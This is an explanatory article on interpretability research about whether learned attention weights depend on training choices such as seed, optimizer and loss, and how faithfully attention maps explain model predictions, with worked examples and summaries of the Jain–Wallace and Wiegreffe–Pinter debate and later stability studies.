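# Whether learned attention weights depend on how a model was trained

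## What attention weights are and what it would mean for them to be primitive

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that gives a number to each part of an input, such as each word of a sentence, and then averages the network's internal descriptions of those parts, using the numbers as weights. These attention weights are never negative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over the input. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used such a mechanism to let a translation system draw on different source words for each word of its output. They also plotted the weights as greyscale grids that show which French words line up with which English ones. Such plots, often called attention maps, have since become a common way to explain what a model relied on.

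Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against using attention weights to explain a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing in part that an attention distribution "is not a primitive". A primitive, in this sense, is a quantity that one can take as given and vary on its own. Attention weights do not seem to be primitive, because the network computes them from parameters that it learned together with all its others. This raises the wider question of how much the weights depend on the loss, the optimizer and chance events in a particular training run.

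### From scores to weights

The simplest case is a text classifier with a single attention layer. A recurrent neural network, which processes words in order, produces a vector hₜ (a hidden state) for each position t. A scoring function then turns each hidden state into a single number, the score eₜ. In the additive version, which goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues, the score is

eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)

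where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters and Q is a query vector, for instance an encoding of the question that the system has to answer. The softmax function converts the scores into weights, and the weights produce an average of the hidden states:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

c = Σₜ αₜhₜ

A final layer with its own parameters w computes the prediction ŷ = σ(w·c), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

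In an invented three-word film review, "truly moving film", the words have scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Besides these weights, the rest of the computation requires only one number per word, zₜ = w·hₜ, which is the evidence for a positive verdict that the final layer computes from that word's hidden state. If these numbers are 2.0, 2.4 and 2.1, their weighted average is 2.29, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.908 that the review is positive.

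The three evidence values are deliberately close together because, as Bahdanau and colleagues point out, each hidden state of their bidirectional network contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words. The weight of 0.67 falls on the hidden state at "moving", which may also contain a good deal of information about "truly" and "film". An attention map that colours in the word "moving" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the weight applies to the hidden state rather than to the word alone.

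The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes this much further. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network and built the model around attention. Each position supplies a query, a key and a value, all three of them vectors. The score is the dot product of one position's query with another position's key, and the whole operation, for all positions at once, is

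Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. The division by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Without it, Vaswani and colleagues suspected, large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls.

A transformer layer runs several such mechanisms in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices for producing queries, keys and values. The original model had eight heads per layer and six layers in its encoder, the half that processes the input. Each of these 48 heads computes a separate distribution for every position, so a sentence of twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) yields 960 attention distributions in the encoder alone. A single attention map of a transformer therefore shows either one head or an average over many. From the second layer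 on, the vectors that a head averages are outputs of the layer below and already mix information from several positions. A residual connection also adds each layer's input to its output, so some information bypasses the attention weights.

### From training to weights

Two steps lead from a training run to an attention map. Training turns an architecture, a dataset, a loss and a procedure into parameters, here written θ. The trained network then turns θ and an input x into weights:

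θ = Train(architecture, data, loss, procedure)

α = A(x; θ)

The loss, or training objective, is the function that training minimizes, including any added penalties or rewards. The procedure is everything else that shapes the result. For their base model, Vaswani and colleagues used the Adam optimizer for 100,000 steps, raised the learning rate over the first 4,000 steps and lowered it afterwards, and applied dropout, which switches off a random tenth of certain activations at each step. They also softened the target labels slightly, which is part of the loss. The procedure also includes a random seed. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) names the two things that vary between runs of the same recipe for pre-training a language model: the initial values of the parameters and the order of the training examples.

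In the second step, the formulas above give exactly one set of attention weights once the parameters and the input are fixed and dropout is off, as it normally is after training. Nobody in the debate disputes this, and the disagreement is about what determines θ.

In ordinary training nobody tells the network what the correct weights are. Bahdanau and colleagues trained the scoring function jointly with the rest of the system, by letting the gradient of the loss flow back through the softmax. For the small classifier, with the usual cross-entropy loss and a true label y of 0 or 1, a line of calculus gives the gradient at each score:

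∂L/∂eₜ = (ŷ − y) · αₜ · (zₜ − z̄)

where z̄ is the weighted average of the evidence values. If the review really is positive, the gradient at "moving" is (0.908 − 1) × 0.67 × (2.4 − 2.29), or about −0.007, and gradient descent pushes that score up a little. It pushes the other two down.

The first factor shrinks towards zero as the prediction approaches the label, so if a model already classifies well, further training changes its attention little. A different loss on the prediction would replace this factor, and a penalty on the attention weights would add a separate term. The second factor is the weight that the position already has, so the initial weights influence what the model learns. The third is small whenever the hidden states carry similar evidence. Because the same parameters produce the scores for every input, an update made for this review also shifts the weights on other reviews.

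None of this proves that different training runs end with different attention weights, because different parameters can yield identical ones. For example, doubling every query vector in a transformer head and halving every key vector leaves all the dot products unchanged, and so all the attention weights. Whether attention weights are stable across runs is a separate empirical and mathematical question that comparing parameters will not answer.

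### Two questions about "primitive"

The word "primitive" covers two questions that are easy to run together.

One question is whether attention weights can vary independently of the parameters that compute them. Anyone can open a trained model, replace weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 with three other numbers, and run the final layer on the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that no trained attention mechanism produced the new numbers. Overwriting sets the weights separately for each input, whereas changing the parameters moves the weights on all inputs together, and there may be no setting of the parameters that yields the chosen numbers on every input.

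The other question is whether the data and the architecture alone determine the weights, or whether the loss and the training procedure matter too. A "no" to the first question does not answer this one, as linear regression shows. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) fit a line that predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese, with a slope of 0.77. The slope is not primitive, because a fitting procedure computed it, but any optimizer that reaches the minimum of the squared error will find the same slope from any starting point.

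Even in so simple a case, the best prediction depends on the loss. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that the best prediction for given inputs is the average outcome under squared error and the median under absolute error. In classification, minimizing the error rate requires only the most probable class, while minimizing a loss based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence requires the full set of probabilities. Their result concerns the best possible predictions, not what happens inside the model. Attention weights are internal, so they could in principle vary even among models that make identical predictions.

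### Measuring how far weights and predictions move

To say that weights changed "a lot" while predictions "hardly" did, one needs a measure for each. Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter use the same pair. For two attention distributions α and β over the same input, with m = (α + β)/2 as their midpoint, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL[α‖m] + ½ KL[β‖m]

where KL[α‖m] = Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of α from m. With natural logarithms the JSD runs from 0, for identical distributions, to ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions that share no position. For two sets of predicted probabilities ŷ and ŷ′ over the possible labels, the total variation distance is

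TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − ŷ′ᵢ|

and runs from 0 to 1.

If "truly" and "moving" exchange weights in the invented review, the distribution becomes 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The JSD between the old and new weights is 0.25, more than a third of the maximum, and the attention map now highlights a different word. Yet the probability of a positive verdict falls only from 0.908 to 0.887, a TVD of 0.021. One should expect a high JSD with a low TVD whenever the hidden states carry nearly the same evidence.

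The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the weights at each position and ignores the words there, so a shift of weight from "moving" to a near-synonym beside it counts as much as a shift to a comma. Transformers are also hard to compare because renumbering the heads in a layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, does not change the layer's behaviour. "Head 3" in one training run therefore has no built-in counterpart in another, and researchers must first match the heads across runs or compare some summary of them.

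### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that people find convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the interpretation faithful.

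An attention map that highlights "moving" in a positive review is plausible to anyone who speaks English. But the arithmetic above gives some reason to doubt that it is faithful, since the classifier would have produced almost the same output with the weight elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that in such a case a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also hold that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

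*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. This seems sensible for attention, where the useful question is then how faithful an attention map is for a given model, task and kind of input.

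### Three claims a reader may draw from a map

Someone who looks at the attention map of "truly moving film" may draw a conclusion about this model's prediction, about any model trained the same way, or about film reviews. Evidence for one of these conclusions can provide no support for another.

The claim about a single prediction requires only a faithful map. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss a bank that refuses someone a loan based on a model's output. They write about Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features, but the example also applies to attention. The applicant wants to know about the model that the bank used. Even if a second training run would have produced a model that reached its output for different reasons, knowing this wouldn't help the applicant or make an accurate account of the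 first model any less accurate.

One argument against this separation relies on an assumption that is hard to defend, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind much work on faithfulness, but they do not defend it. Anyone who accepts it must call an explanation method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree, so instability across runs would count even against the claim about a single prediction. However, two computer programs can sort every list into the same order by quite different steps, and accurate descriptions of them would differ.

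A claim about any model trained in the same way does require attention weights to be stable across training runs. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, the one trained model that a researcher examines, from the procedure, which includes the architecture, training data, initialization scheme and loss. A finding about the artifact may depend on its random seed. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) formalizes this distinction for other kinds of explanation by comparing the explanation of one fixed model with the expected explanation over all the models that a learning process generates. For attention, the expected value needs to be reported with a measure of spread, because the average map may not match any trained model, as when half the runs put most weight on "moving" and the other half on "film".

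The claim about the data or the task has the strictest requirements. Chen and colleagues give the example of biologists looking for the genes behind a patient's response to a cancer drug. The biologists aren't interested in the particular model, and many models may represent the underlying process equally well. A conclusion about the genes should therefore hold when the seed or optimizer changes, since neither is a fact about biology. A change of loss is harder to judge. If the model is now trained to predict a median instead of an average, the question has changed too, and different weights may be appropriate.

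Stability is also not enough to support this last claim. Freiesleben and colleagues split the expected error of such an inference into the variance between trained models and the squared bias, where the bias is the gap between the average model's answer and the ideal model's. Retraining with new seeds can reveal the variance, but not a bias that all the runs share. They also argue that the individual elements of a neural network generally don't represent anything in the world, and that only the model as a whole does. If that holds for attention weights, an attention map that was identical in every run could still fail to describe film reviews.

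## Changing the attention weights inside a trained model

The dispute over attention began when Jain and Wallace trained ordinary attention models, replaced the weights that a model had computed for a text with other weights, and measured how much the prediction changed. Often it hardly changed, and they concluded that one cannot say a model made a prediction because it attended to particular words.

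### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Most of their models processed the text with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the words in both directions, followed by one attention layer and one final layer. For comparison, they trained models with a much simpler encoder, in which each hidden state depends only on the word at its own position. Seven of the tasks were two-way classification of texts such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. The others were question answering and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The texts ranged from single sentences to hospital records, the longest of which averaged more than 2,000 tokens. Two of the datasets, SST (sentences from film reviews, 19 tokens on average) and IMDb (whole reviews, 179 tokens on average), come up repeatedly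 in the later debate.

The cruder of their two edits was to shuffle the attention weights. For each test example, they moved the weights to random positions 100 times, left the hidden states alone, and took the median change in the prediction. In one negative IMDb review, the word "waste" had the highest weight, and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. They found many examples like this across the datasets, in which one word had a large weight but shuffling made little difference.

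The other edit was a deliberate search for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the original ones that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. For an input x with original weights α, the search looks for k new distributions at once:

maximize Σᵢ JSD[α⁽ⁱ⁾, α] + (1 / k(k−1)) Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD[α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾]

subject to TVD[ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α)] ≤ ε for every i

The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance among the new distributions, which keeps the search from finding the same distribution k times. Jain and Wallace set the tolerance ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, they replaced the hard constraint with a heavy penalty on any excess over ε, ran gradient descent, and kept the largest JSD among the distributions within the limit. For the negative review, the search moved the emphasis from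 "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

They report the results as histograms, without percentages. In most of the histograms, many examples lie near the maximum JSD of 0.69, and they describe such cases as frequent. Even a strongly peaked original distribution did little to prevent this. The clearest exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. The models with the simpler encoder also behaved more as one would expect if attention mattered.

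### Why such different weights can give the same prediction

In the small classifier described earlier, the weights affect the prediction only through the weighted average of the evidence values, z̄ = Σₜ αₜzₜ. Any other non-negative weights β therefore give exactly the same prediction if they satisfy two equations:

Σₜ βₜ = 1 and Σₜ βₜzₜ = z̄

If three words have evidence values of 1, 0 and −1, the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) give an average of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and so do the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights is about 0.15. All weights that give this average have the form (0.5 + s, 0.5 − 2s, s), with s between 0 and 0.25, and none of them diverge more from the original weights than (0.5, 0.5, 0) does.

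With three words, two equations leave one direction in which the weights can move. With the 179 tokens of an average IMDb review, they leave 177, and near-maximal divergence becomes easy to reach. Suppose z̄ is 2 and the review contains two words with weights of 0.005 each, one with an evidence value of 3 and the other with a value of 1. Putting half of the total weight on each gives an average of 2, so the prediction does not change, but the JSD is about 0.67. This works whenever the review has a low-weight word on each side of the average.

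Changing the attention weights alters the prediction when the only words with strong evidence already have most of the weight. Jain and Wallace suggest that this happens in the diabetes records, where a few tokens almost determine the prediction. Such changes should also affect the prediction more often with their simpler encoder, because evidence at one position cannot spread to the others as it can in an LSTM. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how widely the influence on each hidden state spreads over the input, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For bidirectional LSTMs with ordinary softmax attention, the averages were 0.71 on IMDb and 0.93 on SST.

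Attention weights can change more without much effect on the prediction when the model is confident. If the predicted probability is 0.998, the weighted evidence is about 6.2, and it can fall to 4.4 or rise without limit while the probability stays within 0.01 of its original value. At a probability of 0.5, the same tolerance allows the evidence to shift by only 0.04 either way. The weights can change less in a task with many possible answers, because the new weights must preserve several numbers instead of one. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's observation that it was hard to shuffle the weights randomly without changing the predictions on the CNN news questions, the most open-ended of the tasks.

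### Longer inputs and transformer heads

A transformer head passes on a whole vector, so new weights must preserve many numbers at once to leave everything after the head unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is still possible for long inputs. Let a be one position's attention weights over n tokens, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors that the tokens contribute to the head's output, which is then aT. A change ã to the weights has no effect on this output, and keeps the sum at one, if

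ãT = 0 and Σₜ ãₜ = 0

Each vector in T is computed from a value vector of length dᵥ, so the rank of T (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most dᵥ. The two conditions therefore amount to at most dᵥ + 1 independent equations, which leaves at least n − dᵥ − 1 free directions. In the three-word example, where each word contributes a single number, the one free direction is (1, −2, 1). Subtracting 0.2 times this vector from (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). A softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can produce (0.501, 0.498, 0.001), which is the result of subtracting 0.199 times the vector instead.

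Since softmax weights are all positive, a small enough step in any free direction keeps them positive. BERT, a widely used transformer language model, has heads with dᵥ = 64, so alternative weights exist for every input of 66 tokens or more. Brunner and colleagues call such weights non-identifiable, meaning the head's output does not determine them uniquely. The theorem does not establish how different the alternatives are. If nearly all the weight is on one token, they may all be very close to the original weights.

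Non-identifiability matters even though the weights can be read directly, because part of what an attention map shows may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting that part and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, the effective and raw weights were identical for passages of up to 64 tokens and became less correlated as passages grew longer. In the middle layers, the raw weights peaked on a separator token that marks the end of a text segment, but the effective weights did not.

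Effective attention can contain negative numbers, which makes it awkward to read as a map. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, offer a version that always sums to one and claim to prove that it is never negative. This claim is false in general, since with evidence values of 1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their projection gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Their central idea does not depend on the claim. Two sets of weights that produce the same output from the same hidden states still share one effective part, and that part is a better candidate for an explanation than the raw weights.

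Brunner's proof also leaves out a constraint on the scores. A head computes them from queries and keys of length dₖ, so its score matrix for a whole text can have a rank of at most dₖ. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, tested whether alternative weights respect this limit. For IMDb reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternatives per review by Brunner's method and calculated the scores each one would require. Every score matrix had full rank, above the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternatives.

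Random constructions of this kind cannot rule out that a carefully chosen alternative would pass, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that attention weights can still be non-unique. Their test is also lenient because it checks whether some set of queries and keys could produce the weights for one review, whereas a real head must compute its queries and keys for all reviews with the same learned matrices.

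### "Not a primitive"

The limit on rank makes concrete Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that no trained attention mechanism produced the new weights. They add that people read attention as an explanation because training led the model to attend to certain tokens, and that overwriting the weights removes this link. In their search, Jain and Wallace could also choose roughly 780,000 numbers across the 4,356 IMDb test reviews, with no constraint linking one review to another. They acknowledge that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention module itself.

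How much this matters depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the model classified a review as negative because the weight was on "waste", then changing the weight and holding everything else fixed is a fair test, wherever the new weights came from. The final layer in these classifiers only computes w·c, so averages with the same w·c give the same prediction, even if they are unlike any that occurred in training. Unfamiliar averages are a more serious concern in a deep transformer, where many nonlinear layers follow.

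If the claim is instead that an equally good model would have highlighted "was", the objection succeeds, because changing one model's attention weights does not produce another model.

Meister and colleagues compared two ways of pushing attention weights away from those of a trained base model. In one, they froze the base model's parameters and changed the attention weights. In the other, they trained a new model with the same push. They tested both on a bidirectional LSTM and on a small transformer with two layers and one head per layer. The average JSD from the base model was between 0.57 and 0.67 in every case and nearly the same for both methods, so the difference in accuracy is not due to one method moving the weights further.

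| Model | Dataset | Base accuracy | Frozen parameters | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | IMDb | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 20 Newsgroups | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| LSTM | SST | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Transformer | IMDb | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Transformer | 20 Newsgroups | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | SST | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

On IMDb, forcing new attention weights on frozen parameters lowered accuracy by 14 points for the LSTM and 18 for the transformer, while the new models lost at most 2. Meister and colleagues infer that the new models moved information to different hidden states, where the new weights could still pick it up. A sentence in their appendix attributes this to the frozen models, presumably by mistake, since a frozen encoder cannot move information. The contrast is weaker for the transformer on SST, where even the frozen version lost only 3 points.

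These losses can be consistent with Jain and Wallace's results, in which edits left predictions almost unchanged. Jain and Wallace required each prediction to stay within ε and accepted whatever distance from the original weights their search could reach, which was small in the diabetes cases. Meister and colleagues used a loss function that lets predictions change in exchange for more distance. It is quite possible that many reviews have very different weights that preserve the prediction and others do not, in which case a method that requires a large distance for every review will get the others wrong.

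The comparison supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that the weights and the hidden states fit each other, and that changing the weights alone can break the fit. But it also suggests that the data don't determine the attention map, since the new models had very different weights from the old ones and were about as accurate.

### "Existence does not entail exclusivity"

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reply that people offer attention as an explanation of a prediction, not as the only possible one. A final layer can combine 179 numbers into the same result in many ways, but the trained model used one particular combination, and finding another does not make an account of that one false.

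This is right about what the model computed. Finding other attention weights that give the same prediction does not show that the model used them. But Jain and Wallace were asking what was responsible for the prediction, and the alternatives matter to that question. If almost any weights would have led to the same prediction, the particular weights the model used do not explain it.

The shuffling experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the adversarial search. The search shows that at least one very different set of weights would have given much the same prediction, but most other sets could still change it. In the "waste" review, at least half of the random shuffles changed the prediction by no more than 0.006, so the placement of the weights seems to have made little difference to that prediction.

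A review can also contain several passages that would each be enough for a verdict. Naim and Asher suggest that having several attention maps may be harmless in this case, because each map could point to a sufficient reason. Jain and Wallace allow for this possibility but would want the model to highlight all such passages. They disagree partly about what a reader wants from an explanation. One sufficient passage is enough for someone checking whether a verdict had any sensible basis, but not for someone checking that the model did not use a forbidden passage, such as a mention of the applicant's sex.

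Wiegreffe and Pinter are convinced by the other half of the original study, which found that attention weights agreed only weakly with two standard measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output when the word is left out. They also concede that if an explanation has to reveal how inputs lead to outputs, it is reasonable to demand that it be exclusive. They trained adversarial models from scratch and confirmed that attention can diverge while predictions stay similar on some tasks, though they think the per-example search considerably exaggerates how easy this is.

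They also argue that a task is a poor test of whether attention explains anything if a model can do the task without learned attention. To check this, they trained models whose attention was fixed at equal weights for all words. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the AG News articles. They therefore dropped both news datasets from their later experiments. This seems a fair way to choose test cases, but it also gives anyone reading an AG News classifier's attention map a reason not to rely on it.

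### The debate since 2019

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the papers that took up the argument in *Is Attention Explanation?*. Some of these papers added to the case against attention. Serrano and Smith, for example, found that removing the items with the highest attention flipped a model's decision less often than removing the items that gradients ranked highest. Other researchers studied why attention fails as an explanation and tried to fix it. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states distinct from one another, and reported that attention then gave more faithful explanations. The algebra suggests the same result, since the weights affect the output more when the hidden states differ more.

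The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues found that in tasks with a single text, such as sentiment classification, attention acts much like a gate that scales the hidden states. In translation and in tasks that compare two texts, altering the learned weights substantially reduced performance. Jain and Wallace's strongest results come mainly from single-text classification, so they are weak evidence about translation systems or large language models.

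The survey records a stronger version of the "not a primitive" objection from Ju and colleagues, who deny that a model with manipulated weights counts as a trained model. Grimsley and colleagues went further and argued that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation, because one cannot isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the network. Neely and colleagues questioned a test that both sides had accepted, which compares attention with established explanation methods. They found that these methods agree only slightly with one another, so disagreement with them is weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

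Recent work has not settled the debate. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention as an explanation, though not the only one, and checks this by deleting the most-attended sentences from a legal case to see whether the prediction changes. This avoids the objection about foreign weights, because the model computes new weights for the shortened text. However, it tests the importance of the sentences, not of their weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) holds that inspecting attention weights alone cannot establish causes, so some intervention is necessary.

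*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines which interventions count when judging whether an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the input mattered, is faithful. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict what happens under a given family of interventions and training has prepared the model for those interventions. Overwriting the attention of an ordinary model fails the second condition. The definition turns the "not a primitive" objection into a requirement that a developer can meet by including the edits in training.

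Rašajski et al. (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, do something close to this in a system that analyses faces. They replace the learned weights with random ones and treat the difference in output as the direct causal effect of attention:

effect = ŷ(x, a) − ŷ(x, ã), where ã = softmax(z) and z is random noise

They then train the model to make this difference predict the correct label, so the random weights are no longer outside what the model was trained on. But the size of the effect then depends partly on the new loss, so it is weak evidence of how much attention mattered in a model trained without that loss.

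For an ordinary model, overwriting the attention weights measures how far they can move before the output changes, given the model's hidden states and final layer. If they can move far, there is good reason to doubt that a particular weight was decisive for a particular prediction. But the test holds the model's parameters fixed, so its result would be the same even if every training run ended with identical attention weights. Finding out whether another seed, optimizer or loss would lead to different attention weights requires training those other models.

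## Retraining with only the random seed or the optimizer changed

A new random seed can change a model's attention weights, so if the weights differ after retraining with a different loss, the loss may not be the cause. Judging the loss's effect requires knowing how far the weights move when only the seed changes. Suppose that models retrained with only a new seed have an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.10 from the base model. A new loss that gives a divergence of 0.12 would have had little visible effect, but a divergence of 0.40 would need explaining.

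### Recurrent classifiers

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their LSTM classifier with eight different seeds and plotted, for each test text, the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence between these models' attention weights and the base model's. On the film-review sentences of SST, attention hardly depended on the seed. On the diabetes records, the seed's effect depended on the class. The weights were close to arbitrary for patients without the diagnosis, so Wiegreffe and Pinter were less impressed that Jain and Wallace's search had found very different weights for the same records.

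The gradient given earlier for the small classifier suggests a reason. It contains the factor zₜ − z̄, the difference between one word's evidence and the average. A record of a patient with diabetes usually contains a few words that indicate the disease, but hardly any word is evidence that a patient does not have it. If all the words in a record carry similar evidence, this factor is close to zero, and training on that record barely changes the attention scores. The weights must still sum to one, so how they are distributed depends largely on the initial values and the updates made for other records.

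An experiment with a different explanation method supports this account. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a pre-trained transformer on each of several datasets, with a new seed each time. In one dataset of ten-word sentences, one class always contained the name "John" and the other "James", and explanations from different copies agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Every copy still classified the sentences perfectly, but the average correlation between one copy's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7 for that class.

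Loncour and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and gives each word a share of the credit, so their figures do not measure raw attention weights. They also found that the stability of explanations differed more between tasks than between classes. Explanations were more stable for sorting astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for sorting news from opinion. They suspect this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, although the texts in the two tasks also differed in length and language.

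Wiegreffe and Pinter provide another rough estimate of ordinary variation. They trained some models only to reproduce the base model's predicted probabilities, with no attention term in the loss. The average JSD between their attention and the base model's was 0.043 on IMDb, 0.056 on the anemia records, 0.075 on SST and 0.098 on the diabetes records. These distances are small, since the maximum is 0.693. They may understate the effect of a new seed, because copying the base model's probabilities could also pull attention towards the base model's. Even so, small differences between single runs are unreliable. On IMDb, adding a very weak reward for moving away from the base model's attention gave an average JSD of 0.027, which is lower than without the reward.

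Other researchers found less stability on some of the same data. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained ten LSTM classifiers and ten convolutional ones, which read short windows of words, on each of several datasets. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds, and results on the diabetes records were again especially unstable. In one example, two convolutional sentiment classifiers made the same correct and confident prediction while attending to completely different words. *SEAT* (2022), which proposes a replacement for ordinary attention, reports heavy tails in the JSD between seeds on SST and concludes that ordinary attention is unstable.

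These results conflict less than they seem to. If most sentences have a JSD near zero and a minority have a large one, readers can call the distribution either robust or heavy-tailed. Lists of top words are also more sensitive than the JSD. If three words have weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 in one run and 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 in another, the JSD is below 0.001, but a different word comes first. Madhyastha and Jain compare such lists using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of distinct words across both lists that the lists share. Two nine-word lists that share six words have a distance of 50%. If the figure of 40–60% is a Jaccard distance, the lists still shared more than half their words.

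Madhyastha and Jain saw similar instability when they explained the models with gradients or with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. This makes it less likely that attention causes the instability. Different seeds may produce classifiers that rely on different words. If so, the attention maps could differ even though each is accurate for its own model.

### Matching heads between transformers

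Researchers have to match the heads of two transformers before comparing them. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) match each head to the most similar head in the other model. They trained decoder-only language models, in which each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The smaller models had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer. Half had the usual feed-forward blocks (MLPs) between attention layers, and the rest had only attention. With two optimizers, there were 24 smaller configurations, plus two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2-small. They trained each smaller configuration 50 times and each GPT-2-small version 5 times, for a total of 1,210 models.

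Their score compares the heads of one refit, the anchor, with the heads in the same layer of every other refit:

1. Run both models on the same prompt, write out each head's attention weights for all tokens as one long list, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. This is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and for attention weights it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).
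2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average among the heads in that layer of the other refit.
4. Average these best matches over all the other refits.

In an invented example with a three-token prompt, the anchor head always attends to the previous token, except at the first token, which has no predecessor and can attend only to itself.

| Head | Weights at token 1 | Weights at token 2 | Weights at token 3 |
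|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Refit, head A | 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Refit, head B | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The cosine similarity is 2.5 / (1.73 × 1.49), or 0.97, with head A and 1/3 with head B, so the best match is 0.97. If the best match in a second refit were 0.85, the anchor head's stability over the two refits would be 0.91.

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, MLPs and the Adam optimizer, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Other configurations had a similar dip. In almost all the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. These deeper models also had the widest gap between the most and least stable layers.

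Unstable heads can still contribute to a model's predictions. Bali and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than their neighbours, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

Bali and colleagues also cut 20 texts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. In a decoder-only model, later words cannot change the attention of earlier tokens, so the weights for the first five words are the same in every version. The drop must come from the later tokens, which have more tokens to attend to. Scores from short prompts therefore probably overstate how similar heads would be on a long document.

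### What the score can and cannot show

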